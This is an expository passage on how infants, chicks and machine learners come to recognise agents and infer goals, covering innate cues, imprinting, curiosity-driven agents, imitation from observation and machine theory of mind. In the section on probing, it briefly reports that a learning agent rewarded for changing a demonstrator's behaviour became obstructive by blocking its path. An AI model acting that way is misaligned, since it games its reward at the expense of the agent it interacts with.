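Three-month-olds also have plenty of experience of acting. Van den Berg and Gredebäck describe research in which fetuses at 22 weeks of gestation moved their hands differently depending on where the hand was going. Newborns slowly stretch their arms towards objects, and infants who can't yet grasp a toy will stare at it and move their mouths. Juvrud and Gredebäck have proposed that infants learn about efficiency from such attempts, by noticing when their own movements stray from the straight path to a target, and that this learning may begin in the womb. None of the experiments with three-month-olds rules this out, because infants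 who fail to reach an object have still experienced trying to get it.

Infants of this age could therefore have developed an idea of goals without experience, learned it by watching, or learned it from their own early, clumsy movements. Testing infants a few hours after birth would rule out most learning by watching, but not learning from movements in the womb. Researchers can control experience much more strictly in chicks, by deciding what the chicks see from the moment they hatch.

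## Can a few innate cues start the learning?

Animals may start life with crude detectors of living things that only direct an ordinary learning process towards the right part of the scene. This position lies between an innate model of agents and no innate help at all, and experiments on newly hatched chicks support it. A chick that hatches in darkness can walk within hours, so researchers can test its preferences before it has seen another animal.

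### What a chick walks towards

Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested 765 chicks that had never seen anything. Their films showed a walking hen as 13 dots of light on its main joints. People who watch such dots move see a walking animal. Each chick spent six minutes in a runway with a different film at each end, and the researchers recorded how long it stayed near each.

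The chicks preferred the walking hen to the same dots rotating as one rigid object, and to dots moving at random. But they did not prefer it to a scrambled hen, in which every dot moved exactly as before but in a slightly different place, so that people no longer saw a hen. They also did not prefer it to a walking cat, even though cats can prey on chicks. Vallortigara and colleagues conclude that chicks are drawn to semi-rigid movement, in which some points stay a fixed distance apart, like two dots on the same limb, while others do not.

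The preference was reliable but modest. In the three tests that compared the hen with other arrangements of her dots, the published statistics imply that the choice of films accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in the chicks' behaviour. The chicks had spent half an hour on a treadmill in the dark, because earlier work had found such activity crucial for developing these preferences. The experiment therefore rules out learning by watching, but other experience may have contributed.

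Movement that starts by itself is another cue. The review *Life is in motion* gives a reason why it is useful by contrasting a branch, which moves because the wind pushes it, with a bird on the branch, which has its own source of energy. *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion* (Lemaire, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which inexperienced chicks preferred to imprint on objects that started moving by themselves and to approach objects that changed speed. Chicks also prefer things that move upwards, according to *A spontaneous gravity prior*. Not every plausible cue works, though. *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues, 2023) reports a null result.

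Human newborns seem to have some of the same preferences. They look more at an object that starts moving by itself and changes speed than at one moving steadily, and they also prefer patterns arranged like a face. But babies in these studies may be a couple of days old, and researchers can't keep them in the dark until the test, so they may already have learned from what they have seen. *When shapes are more than shapes* recommends chicks for this reason, and describes an experiment in which two-day-old chicks that had never seen a face preferred human faces to scrambled images with matching colours.

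In the corridor, a detector like the chick's would pick out the walker but not the box she wants. It also can't distinguish moving dots that depict a hen from the same dots scrambled, so it is very far from the goal attribution that some psychologists find in three-month-old infants.

### From a crude detector to a precise one

Newly hatched geese follow their mother, so they have to learn which animal she is. They do this through filial imprinting, in which a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees during a short period after hatching. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can be another animal, a boot or a box.

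Vallortigara and colleagues favour an explanation with two systems. The first directs the chick's attention to the right kind of thing, and the second learns what that particular thing looks like. The first system can confuse hens with cats, but this rarely matters because the first animal a chick meets is usually its mother.

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, suggests how a simple detector could train a more selective one. In his sketch, a simple image processor in the gosling's brain responds to anything roughly mother-like. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, each response acts as a training label for a separate predictor, which adjusts its connections so that whatever the gosling is seeing will produce a strong "mother" signal in future. When this period ends, the adjustments stop, and the signal becomes a reward for staying close to her. The predictor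 can become much more selective than the image processor because it receives much more detailed information about the scene. Byrnes stresses that he knows little about geese and that this is speculation.

Through imprinting, chicks learn something more precise than the cues that attract them. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, describe chicks that spent their first week with a single virtual object, which rocked back and forth on a screen. All of them imprinted on it, and they later spent 88 percent of their time beside it when the alternative was a blank screen. The chicks then had to choose between their object, usually seen from a new angle, and an unfamiliar one of the same size and colour. The unfamiliar object appeared from the angle the chicks were used to, so on most trials its image was closer to what they had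 grown up with. Even so, 87 percent of the chicks reliably recognised their own object.

The learning stage has biases too, though they need not be about agents. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2025) had chicks imprint on an artificial companion of one colour, then tested them with other colours. The chicks' choices did not fit a model of an unbiased learner.

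A single crude cue will often be wrong, but several together can be fairly reliable. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes a 2026 model by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort in which combining weak innate biases reduces false alarms. Suppose one in ten moving things around a chick is an animal, and each cue responds to 80 percent of animals and 20 percent of everything else. The probability that a moving thing is an animal rises from 10 to 31 percent when one cue responds. If the cues make their mistakes independently, it rises to 64 percent when two respond and 88 percent when three do.

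### Finding hands by what they do

*From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) tests whether a simple cue could help a program learn to recognise hands. Infants pay attention to hands early, but hands are hard for a program to learn about without labels because they are small, change shape constantly and rarely stand out from the rest of a picture.

Their cue was the "mover event", in which something moving makes a stationary thing move or change. The program divides each frame of a film into small squares and looks for a particular sequence:

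1. A square stays unchanged for at least two seconds.
2. Movement enters the square and leaves it again within a second.
3. The square is still for another two seconds, but now looks different.

A hand that picks up a cup produces this sequence, but one that only passes in front of the cup does not, because the square looks the same before and after. The program doesn't need a concept of a hand, a cup or even an object.

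It cut out the part of the image around each event, followed it for two seconds, and used the pictures as examples of a category to learn. About 65 percent of them showed hands. Despite the wrong examples, the first hand detector was right 97 percent of the time when it detected a hand, probably because hands look more like one another than the assorted mistakes do. But it found only 2 percent of the hands in the test films, mostly ones that were grasping something.

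The program then tracked the hands it had found as they changed shape, which gave it new examples of how hands look. It also learned where hands are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms, so it could find a hand in an unfamiliar shape when the arrangement of body parts was familiar. Each method supplied examples for the other. After three rounds, the program was nearly as good as one that had learned from hands labelled by people.

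People tend to look at things as they take hold of them, and the program used this to learn about gaze. At each mover event, it stored a picture of the person's face and the direction from the face to the event. Given a new face, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions. Ullman and colleagues tested this on 807 images, always of a person who had not appeared in the training films. The program's accuracy approached that of two human observers who saw the same images.

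They also tried other ways of choosing the first examples. The table shows how many of each method's 2,500 pictures contained hands.

| How the program chose its examples | Pictures showing hands (percent) |
|---|---|
| Regions that stand out visually | 0.5 |
| Regions likely to contain an object | 0.2 |
| Features typical of people | 1.8 |
| Any movement | 16.8 |
| Mover events | 64.7 |

The detectors also differed. At the point where each found 2 percent of the hands, 91 percent of detections were correct for a detector trained on mover events, compared with 27 percent for one trained on general movement in the same films.

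Films of a person's own hands, taken from near the head, also made poor training material. A detector trained on them was right about 15 percent of the time on other people's freely moving hands, and never more than 5 percent of the time on hands handling objects. This counts against the idea that infants learn to recognise other people's hands just by looking at their own. But the program could only see the hands and had no feeling of moving them, which is what Heyes's theory mainly relies on.

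Besides the cue, the program had built-in ways to detect faces, track moving things and link hands to faces through other body parts. It learned from about an hour of film, much of which showed people moving objects around on tables. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether infants are born sensitive to mover events or learn to notice them very early.

The rival methods date from 2010 or earlier, and neural networks have since replaced them. Current networks can find hands and estimate gaze in ordinary video, typically after training on many labelled images. The experiment therefore can't show that every general learner needs such a cue, but it does show how much a simple one can achieve. The program learned to detect where people's hands were and where people were looking, which would be very useful for working out their goals, but it did not represent people as having goals.

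### Connecting a learned model to feelings

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a different role for innate detectors. He divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, starts without knowledge and learns a model of the world by predicting what it will sense next. The other, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that produce drives such as hunger and pain avoidance.

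The first system can learn what people are and how they behave, but the patterns of activity that represent this knowledge are unlabeled. Suppose a girl sees her brother burn his hand. Some pattern in her cortex represents this event, but it formed during her lifetime, so her genes can't contain instructions for connecting that particular pattern to a feeling of concern. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, and his hypothesis is an attempt to solve it.

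He starts with crude detectors of one's own species, which in humans respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. When a detector responds, it turns on a signal in the brainstem or hypothalamus that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person". Predictors then learn which patterns in the cortex tend to accompany the signal, so the girl's signal will eventually come on when she thinks about her brother while he is at school. The same process can explain fear of spiders. An innate circuit reacts to a scuttling shape, a predictor links the reaction to everything the person knows about spiders, and eventually the word "spider" is enough to make the person nervous.

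The last part of the hypothesis is a brief simulation of another person's feelings. When the girl notices her brother, the "person" signal makes her stop attending to her own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. The part of her world model that represents feelings can then settle on whatever fits her other thoughts, which are about him. A predictor trained by her own burns now signals pain. Because the "person" signal is on, her brainstem treats the pain signal as information about him. An innate circuit makes that information unpleasant for her if she likes him and pleasant if she hates him.

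This resembles the earlier proposal that an infant uses her own actions as labelled examples. The predictor learns about pain from the girl's own pain, then applies what it has learned to someone else. Byrnes thinks this happens because the patterns for "my stomach is getting punched" and "his stomach is getting punched" overlap. But the simulations provide only feelings, so the girl has to use her ordinary model of the world to work out whether her brother can see the moon from his window.

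The detectors therefore aren't essential to learning how people behave. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes says that one could in principle model a person without any emotional reaction, as one can model a car engine. A brain without these cues could still learn to predict people, but its predictions would not trigger the usual social drives. Ullman's program, by contrast, used the cue to select the examples from which it learned what a hand was. Newborns' preference for faces is consistent with either role, so it doesn't by itself show that learning about agents requires an innate cue.

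Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the brief simulations. He considers the particular circuit for compassion and spite much more speculative. His best argument for the detectors is that almost all animals have innate behaviours directed at their own species, such as mating and parenting. Nobody has found the "person" signal in the brain. He suggests looking for it by finding an innate face detector and checking each place it sends signals to.

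### Would agents stand out anyway?

One of Byrnes's readers proposes that a child could learn to pick out agents without any special cue. The child soon learns that objects fall unless something holds them up, and that moving objects tend to keep moving. People and animals keep breaking these rules, so she would naturally group them as things that simple physics can't predict. Because she doesn't know what they will do, she would expect both good and bad from them, so even a fear of strangers would need no innate detector of people. Later she could sort them into friends and enemies by what happens when they are around.

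Simulations offer some support. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) put neural networks in virtual bodies modelled on newborn birds. Each network received images from a head-mounted camera and was trained to predict how they would change when it moved. Its reward was its own prediction error, minus a small penalty for moving, so it learned to seek out views it predicted poorly. The designers gave it no information about other agents and no reward for approaching them.

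Ten of these agents grew up together in a virtual landscape with grass and trees. The researchers then stopped all learning and divided the average distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. The ratio was 0.40, so the agents had formed groups. For ten others that had grown up without companions, the ratio was 1.19 when they met, slightly more spread out than chance. Agents with very weak curiosity did not form groups either.

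McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, used a similar design to imitate an experiment on real zebrafish. The zebrafish had preferred fish with the colouring they grew up with, whatever their own colouring. Four blue and four orange artificial fish grew up in separate tanks, and in later tests they spent 85.9 percent of their time near fish of the familiar colour. All eight showed the preference, though it was weak in three, at 55 to 63 percent. McGraw and colleagues explain that the other fish were the least predictable things in the tank, so curiosity taught the artificial fish to approach them. The learning then had to stop, or the artificial fish would have kept looking for new surprises.

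These experiments show that an attraction to companions can develop from curiosity and a limited period of learning, neither of which is specific to agents. They don't show that agents would stand out in a more realistic world. The tank was a plain white cup with nothing else in it to surprise a fish. Outdoors, leaves in the wind and light on water are also hard to predict, and a learner that only sought surprise might spend its time watching them.

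A better kind of curiosity would draw the learner's attention to things it is learning to predict. A person's movements are puzzling at first but become easier to predict as one learns her habits and goals, whereas the flicker of light on water may never get easier. *Learning in Social Environments with Curious Neural Agents* (2020) describes a network driven by this kind of signal in a virtual world where other agents played peekaboo, chased things and imitated. The network developed a preference for watching animate things. Its designers did build in some structure, giving it separate networks for parts of the world that behave independently.

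The chicks' behavior is harder to explain this way. In Vallortigara's experiment, the random dots never repeated, while the walking hen was a loop of 23 frames. A chick that simply sought surprise should have gone to the random dots, but chicks preferred the hen. A search for learnable patterns would fit better, if a chick can detect one within six minutes of first seeing light. But then the chick should probably have shown no preference between the hen and her scrambled version unless one was easier to learn, and the experiment did not measure that.

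Unpredictability attracts chicks in some circumstances. In six experiments, Lemaire and colleagues showed 276 inexperienced chicks films of one large disc and three small ones. In some films the small discs repeatedly gathered around the large one, like chicks returning to a hen. The researchers expected this to attract the chicks, but the chicks preferred films in which the timing of one disc's movements did not predict when another would move. Either an innate preference for irregular timing or curiosity could explain this result.

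Curiosity also failed to make artificial agents imprint as reliably as chicks. Pak and colleagues raised 312 agents in virtual copies of the chicks' chambers, using three versions of curiosity. Only 37 percent of the agents imprinted, compared with all of the chicks, and only 5 percent recognised their object from new angles, compared with 87 percent of the chicks. More recent models do better. In *Solving the origins of knowledge* (2025), an article for the International Congress of Infant Studies, Justin Wood reports that networks trained to minimise prediction error in copies of the chicks' environments developed the same object recognition skills as the chicks. He argues that social behaviour can also develop without innate social knowledge.

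That may be true of behaviour that develops over days or weeks of company, but it does not explain a preference on first sight. Lee's artificial agents ignored one another if they had grown up alone, while Vallortigara's chicks approached the moving dots without ever having seen another animal. For chicks, then, the most plausible explanation is some innate visual bias towards animal-like movement. Human babies have much longer to learn that people are unusual, and because they can't walk yet, they are not at risk of following the wrong animal. An innate cue may speed up their learning without being necessary for it.

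## Can machines learn from demonstrations by linking them to their own actions?

Engineers can build a learner that has never moved, show it videos of others acting, and then give it a measured amount of practice, which nobody can do with an infant. Machines therefore offer a more direct test of the idea that a learner makes sense of others by connecting what it sees to its own actions.

### Practise first, watch second

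Most methods of learning from demonstration give the learner the demonstrator's commands, which people who copy each other never see. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, gave their learner only a record of the states the demonstrator passed through. It worked out the missing actions from its own experience, in four steps:

1. It tries actions at random and records the state before each one, the action and the state after.
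2. It uses these records to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates P(a | s, s′), the probability that action a led from state s to state s′.
3. It applies the model to each pair of successive states in the demonstration and labels the pair with the most probable action.
4. It trains a policy to copy the labelled demonstration by ordinary behaviour cloning.

Suppose a robot in the corridor has two commands and doesn't know what they do. It tries each of them 100 times. Its wheels sometimes slip, so command 1 moves it left 90 times and right 10 times, and command 2 does the reverse. When the robot then watches the walker step left from the middle, it labels her step "command 1" because 90 of its own 100 moves to the left followed that command. It learns to give command 1 in the middle.

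The result depends on how often the robot has used each command. If it had tried command 1 only 10 times and command 2 100 times, about 9 of its leftward moves would have followed command 1 and 10 would have followed command 2. It would then label the walker's leftward step "command 2" and usually go the wrong way when it tried to copy her. This happens because the model infers the demonstrator's command from both what each command does and how often the learner uses it. Practising at random limits the problem, and it disappears if each command always has its own distinct effect.

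Torabi and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, using demonstrations from programs that had mastered the tasks by reinforcement learning. They compared it with three methods that, unlike theirs, had the demonstrator's actions: plain behaviour cloning and two methods related to IRL, of which GAIL was the stronger. All four methods balanced a pole on a cart as well as the demonstrator. Torabi and colleagues' method did worse than the others at driving a car to a target. It did much better than GAIL at reaching for a target with a robot arm when there were few demonstrations, and almost as well as GAIL at making a simulated ant run.

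The learner needed 1,000 practice steps for the pole and 500,000 for the ant, all before any demonstration. The IRL-related methods needed at least 40 times as many steps to perform as well. The car may have been harder because random driving rarely produces a skilled driver's movements, which leaves gaps in the inverse dynamics model. Performance improved in another version, where the learner practised what it had copied, retrained the model on the new records and copied again.

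The method doesn't represent what the demonstrator wants. But the arm's target changed position in every episode, so the policy had to learn something like "move towards the target", which will often give the same predictions as representing a goal would.

### What the learner took for granted

The demonstrator and the learner had identical simulated bodies and obeyed the same physics. The same measurements, such as position and speed, described both, so the learner did not have to recognise a body from the outside. It learned through practice how its commands changed these measurements. It did not have to learn that a change in the demonstrator corresponded to the same change in itself, which is the difficult part of the correspondence problem for an infant looking at a face.

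In the arm task, Torabi and colleagues also separated the measurements that described the arm from those that described the target, so the learner didn't have to work out which part of the scene was the agent. The method needs no prior about goals or rationality, but its designers supplied this separation and a mapping between self and other.

In research on third-person imitation, the learner sees the demonstrator from outside instead of sharing its viewpoint. Torabi and colleagues describe a 2017 method by YuXuan Liu and others that encodes what the learner and the demonstrator are doing as two sets of features. At each moment, the learner gets more reward the closer its features are to the demonstrator's. The method assumes that the two can move at exactly the same pace, and the learner has to practise again after every new demonstration.

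Many robotics researchers now avoid the problem by putting the camera on the demonstrator's head, so the video shows her hands roughly as a robot's camera would show the robot's grippers. Infants don't get this help, since they never see their mothers' hands from their mothers' viewpoint.

### Learning from other people's keyboards

The labelled actions can come from people instead of the learner. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI project, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play the video game Minecraft from videos that people had posted online. They saw that in Torabi's approach, if the inverse dynamics model labels a sequence badly, the learner has to perform something similar before the model can improve, so a learner that explores badly could get stuck. Baker and colleagues instead paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements.

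After training on 1,962 hours of these recordings, the inverse dynamics model identified key presses with 90.6 percent accuracy. It then labelled the actions in about 70,000 hours of online video for a second network to copy. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings might have been enough to train the inverse dynamics model.

The inverse dynamics model needed only about a hundredth as much data as a network that cloned behaviour from the same recordings. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because the inverse dynamics model can use what happens after an action to identify it. If a tree trunk breaks, the player was probably pressing the attack button. The cloning network can use only what came before, so it has to predict what the player will do, which depends on her intentions. Recognising an action is therefore much easier than predicting one, and knowing someone's goal mainly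 helps with prediction.

The copied policy played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour compared with the paid players' 5.44, but it was a good starting point for reinforcement learning. The programmers chose making a diamond pickaxe as the goal and trained the program further, with rewards that included one for each item needed along the way. The program then made the pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute games, which no program had done before. A network that started from scratch, without the skills learned from the videos, earned almost no reward.

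The learner had never pressed a key before it began to copy. It needed examples of actions paired with their effects, but these could come from other players who used the same controls. An infant can't record the commands that her mother's brain sends to the mother's hand, so she has both the command and the effect only for her own movements.

### Action codes from film alone

Latent-action models start with film that has no action labels at all. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) describes an early example, but most later work builds on a method called LAPO. As Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, explain, LAPO trains two networks together. An inverse dynamics model looks at two successive frames, o and o′, and produces a code z. A forward model receives the first frame and the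 code, and tries to predict the second frame. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

‖predicted o′ − o′‖²

which is the squared error of the prediction. The code has to be small, so that the first network can't just pass on the whole second frame. It has to summarise what changed.

If the walker is the only moving thing in a film of the corridor, a good code needs only two values, one for a step left and one for a step right. The learner would have found her actions without knowing which of its own commands correspond to them. A few labelled examples could then match the commands to the actions.

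If a door swinging in the draught changes more of the picture than the walker does, the code may describe the door. Nikulin and colleagues tested this problem with four simulated bodies, adding moving backgrounds, a shaking camera and changes in colour. LAPO did badly, and their improved version of it was only slightly better than cloning from the few labelled recordings alone. They then used the same labels, which covered 2.5 percent of the data, while learning the codes, not only afterwards. Performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average, reaching 44 percent of what cloning achieved with every action labelled.

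The action labels helped because they showed which changes in the picture came from the agent. The chick's innate attraction to animal-like movement plays a similar role. An infant might get the same help from her own actions, because they let her identify which changes in front of her she is causing.

The labels did not solve the problem of different bodies. When Nikulin and colleagues trained the codes on three bodies and used labels from the fourth, the result was no better than cloning from those labels alone.

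Newer results are more encouraging. Bu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*, compared 41 designs. They trained a network to predict latent actions from video, then trained it on robot recordings with real actions to control a robot arm. It succeeded in 317 of 400 attempts at real tasks, compared with 259 for a network without the latent-action training. In a smaller test, *DreamX* (2026) reports that a simulated robot completed an average of 2.64 tasks in a row when its policy could use latent actions and 2.38 when it could not.

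Bu and colleagues also tested whether the robot's own actions were needed in the middle stage of training, before the network learned to control the robot. The best method without them averaged 71.1 percent success in simulation, and the best method with them averaged 72.1 percent. The actions therefore added little at that stage, but every version used them in the final stage. The films came largely from collections of robot data, which makes it easier to match one body to another.

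Videos of people are harder to use. According to *ConLA* (2026), the codes that an earlier method learned from human videos mostly captured the look of the scene instead of the movement. The system in *GeoLAM* (2026) learns its codes only from human videos, but still uses robot demonstrations with recorded actions to train the policy. The survey *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes other systems that use labelled robot data to shape the codes themselves.

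A latent action describes only what changed between two frames, so even a perfect set of codes would not include a goal.

### How much experience does a robot need?

Most current robot learning from human video uses a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested how much training on robot data such a network needs before it can benefit from videos of people.

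In one task, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons, but only the films of people showed how to sort the eggs by colour. A network trained on the robot recordings sorted 57 percent of the eggs correctly, roughly what random placement would achieve. Adding five hours of human film raised this to 78 percent. Human film also raised the success rate for tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32 to 71 percent.

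Kareer and colleagues then varied how much of the usual range of robot scenes and tasks the network's earlier training covered. The network gained nothing from film of humans when that training covered none or only a quarter of the range, but it gained a lot at three quarters or more. Its internal representations of human and robot scenes were separate at first and overlapped more as the robot training became more varied. Broad knowledge of robot bodies thus seems to have helped the network connect human hands to robot grippers.

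Even the network with no earlier robot training received recordings of similar robot tasks along with the films of people, so the experiment reduced the robot experience without removing it. A clumsy robot might also be unable to use what it had learned from a film. People had steered the robots by remote control, so the recordings gave the network experience of a body but not of choosing its actions.

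Engineers had also done part of the matching. They tracked each person's hands in three dimensions and treated the palm, middle finger and ring finger as a gripper. They couldn't reliably tell how open a hand was, so the network learned from robot recordings alone when to close the gripper.

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) did the reverse experiment, keeping the robot data fixed and increasing the amount of film of people from 1 to 100 percent of about 1,850 hours. On a real two-handed robot, errors in predicting where the wrist should move fell by 20 percent for one type of network and 19 percent for another. Errors in predicting wrist rotation and finger positions did not fall consistently. Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose only from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for one network and from 39.6 to 45.4 percent for the other. Yuan and colleagues suggest that errors in tracking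 hands and differences between human and robot bodies limit what robots can learn from the film. For example, a robot may reach for a cup as a person does but have to grip it differently.

The best evidence that a robot can do without its own experience comes from *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), whose system used no robot data. People wearing camera glasses recorded 30 minutes of each task, and the robot then succeeded 92.5 percent of the time on average across four real tasks. This was 41 percentage points better than training on recordings made by steering a robot by remote control for the same amount of time. *Human-as-Humanoid* (2026) also reports that a robot could pour water and twist caps after fine-tuning only on human demonstrations.

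Both systems rely on engineered conversions. *Human-as-Humanoid* turns the positions of points on a person's body into commands for a humanoid robot with 60 degrees of freedom. Wang and colleagues convert the video into a robot-usable description of how hands and objects interact. A learner can therefore get the mapping between self and other either by acting or by having an engineer build it. For a few household tasks, the built-in mapping is now good enough to make practice unnecessary.

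None of these experiments is a strong test of goal inference, because the networks were given descriptions of what the people were trying to do and did not have to work it out. Kareer and colleagues gave their network written descriptions of each step in the human films. Yuan and colleagues cut their films into complete actions, each with a recognisable goal, and used a program to describe them in words. Using uncut films or two-word descriptions led to larger errors.

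*Zero-WAM* (2026) comes closer, because a film of a person can replace the written instruction. After training on many robot tasks, the robot carried out unfamiliar tasks in simulation, and unfamiliar arrangements of tasks in the real world, without any robot data for them. It must have extracted some information about what to do from the film. It may have inferred the person's goal, or only a sequence of visible changes to reproduce, which would often lead to the same behaviour. Researchers could test this by showing the robot a person who tries and fails to open a jar, and seeing whether it opens the jar or copies the failure.

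### Using oneself as a model of someone else

A learner that already pursues goals can use its own policy to infer another agent's goals. The agents in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) do this by estimating which goal would have led them to act as the other agent did.

Each agent has a network that takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its guess about the other player's goal. The network outputs a probability for each action. To interpret the other player's move, the agent runs the same network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its guess, g, to make the observed action more probable:

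g ← g + η ∇ log π(a | s, g, own goal)

Here s is the state from the other player's position, a is the action that player took, and π is the agent's own policy. ∇ is the direction in which a small change to g raises the logarithm most, and η sets the size of the change. In most experiments, the agent made ten such adjustments after each move, without changing its policy. It then used the most likely goal to choose its next action.

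This is close to the inverse planning in the corridor, except that the agent's own policy replaces the Boltzmann formula. The agent assumes that others plan as it does, so it doesn't need a theory of how they plan.

Raileanu and colleagues tested this in three small grid games. In the coin game, each of two players had a secret colour. They shared a reward for collecting coins of either player's colour and lost reward for coins of a third colour, so it helped to work out the partner's colour. The self-modelling agents collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third, while agents in the comparison groups collected the two equally often. Some of the comparison agents had no model of their partner. Others had learned to predict its next action and were right about half the time, but they did not work out which coins it wanted.

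In the recipe game, two players competed for scarce ingredients. The self-modelling agent won about 75 to 80 percent of games against the same types of opponent, while the opponents won 15 to 20 percent. In the door game, one player had to hold open the right door while the other walked through it. The self-modelling agent had a smaller advantage in this game because it could understand its partner's role only after learning to play that role itself. Across the three games, it correctly inferred the other player's goal by the end of about 60 to 80 percent of episodes. An agent that was told the other player's goal did even better.

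The comparison does not isolate the benefit of using oneself as the model, because the self-modelling agent also had an explicit list of possible goals, and none of its rivals tried to infer a goal from such a list. A fairer rival would have had the same list and a separate network for the other player. But somebody would have had to label the other player's goals to train that network. The self-modelling agent had access to its own goals, so it got labelled examples without outside labelling. An infant's own actions might give her the same advantage.

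The method should fail when the other agent is too different from the learner, like a walker who tends to step away from the box she wants. A learner that has not yet learned to pursue the goals in question will also have trouble. If it would step left half the time whichever box it wanted, it can't infer which box the walker wants from her step. This resembles the claim that infants have to reach for things before they can understand reaching, although here the requirement follows directly from the method's design.

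Raileanu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the other player is just like the agent itself, and leave cases where this does not hold to later work. They built the assumption in by using the same network weights for both players. The agents learned from experience how to pursue goals, but not that others pursue them in the same way. The assumption was roughly true in these games because the players had learned the same game from the same rewards.

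### Experimenting on the demonstrator

A learner can also act to see how someone else responds, which can provide evidence that watching alone does not. If the observer in the corridor wonders whether the walker wants box A or just likes the left end, it can swap the boxes and see where the walker goes.

Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, trained a learner to do this. One network summarises the demonstrator's behaviour so far as a short list of numbers, m, and another uses m to predict the demonstrator's next action. A third chooses the learner's own actions. Its reward at each step is

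‖m(now) − m(one step earlier)‖²

so it earns more when the summary of the demonstrator changes more. The learner has no other goal. It discovers that it can earn reward by interfering, for example by opening a gap in a wall so that the demonstrator takes a new route.

Shu and colleagues used three grid worlds and a task in which the demonstrator sorted numbers. During training, the layout of each grid world stayed largely the same, and the sorting always began with the same ten numbers. The learner then had to do the demonstrator's task in new settings, using its model of the demonstrator as its own policy. The table shows how often it succeeded.

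| How the learner behaved during training | Passing a wall | Maze | Joining blocks | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only watched | 11% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Acted at random | 13% | 0% | 23% | 80% |
| Sought rarely visited states | 22% | 0% | 31% | 39% |
| Sought actions it predicted badly | 23% | 0% | 36% | 56% |
| Sought changes in the demonstrator's behaviour | 71% | 36% | 43% | 82% |

Probing was much better than watching in all four tasks, but in sorting, random interference was almost as good as probing, probably because changing any number gave the demonstrator a new problem. The passive learner kept seeing nearly the same situation, so much of the benefit of probing may have come from variety. A passive learner shown many different rooms might have learned about as much. Probing is most useful when nobody else arranges the variety, which is usually the case for an infant.

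The method has drawbacks. The learner became obstructive, because blocking the demonstrator's way reliably changes its behaviour. The learner also saw the demonstrator's actions directly, so it did not have to solve the correspondence problem. Shu and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator always reveals its skills and intentions truthfully, but a person who noticed the experiment might behave differently.

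Probing did help when the demonstrator had a hidden goal. In the block task, the demonstrator wanted to join two particular colours, and the learner could predict the demonstrator's actions well only by working out which ones. Shu and colleagues later rewarded learners for helping to finish the task, and those that had probed became better partners than those that had only watched. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because probing only reveals more of the demonstrator's policy.

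## Can a network learn to model agents just by watching them?

A network with no body and no way to interfere can still learn a lot about agents by watching enough of them. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) describes an early attempt to train one this way at the AI company DeepMind. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict others' behaviour from their goals, beliefs and perceptions. Most earlier programs for this task, like the observer in the corridor, had a built-in formula for how agents plan. Rabinowitz and colleagues left the formula out and trained a network to predict behaviour.

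### A series of strangers

The agents moved around a grid of 11 by 11 squares with randomly placed walls and coloured objects. They could step in four directions or stay where they were. The observer, a network called the ToMnet, was given some past episodes of one agent's behaviour and had to predict what that agent would do in a new grid. It repeated this task for each agent in a population.

The ToMnet consists of three networks trained together:

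- The character network turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists up. The total summarises what this agent is like.
- The mental-state network reads the current episode so far, along with the character summary, and produces a summary of the agent's present state of mind.
- The prediction network takes both summaries and the current layout of the grid. It outputs the probability of each next action, which object the agent will end up taking, and where it will spend its time.

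Neither summary has a part reserved for goals or beliefs. Training adjusts all three networks to make the predictions more accurate, and it is again a form of meta-learning, with each agent as a task. Over many agents, the networks' weights come to reflect what the agents have in common, while the character summary records what is distinctive about the one being watched. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare these to the prior and the posterior in Bayes' rule.

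Their simplest population shows how such a prior develops. Each agent chose among the five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. In one version, most agents nearly always took the same action, and in another, most agents mixed their actions fairly evenly. After seeing an agent step left once, an ideal observer who knew the first population would put the chance that it steps left next time at about 96 percent. One who knew the second would say 25 percent, barely more than the 20 percent expected before seeing any steps. Separate ToMnets trained on populations like these came close to the ideal answers, although nobody had told them how the populations differed.

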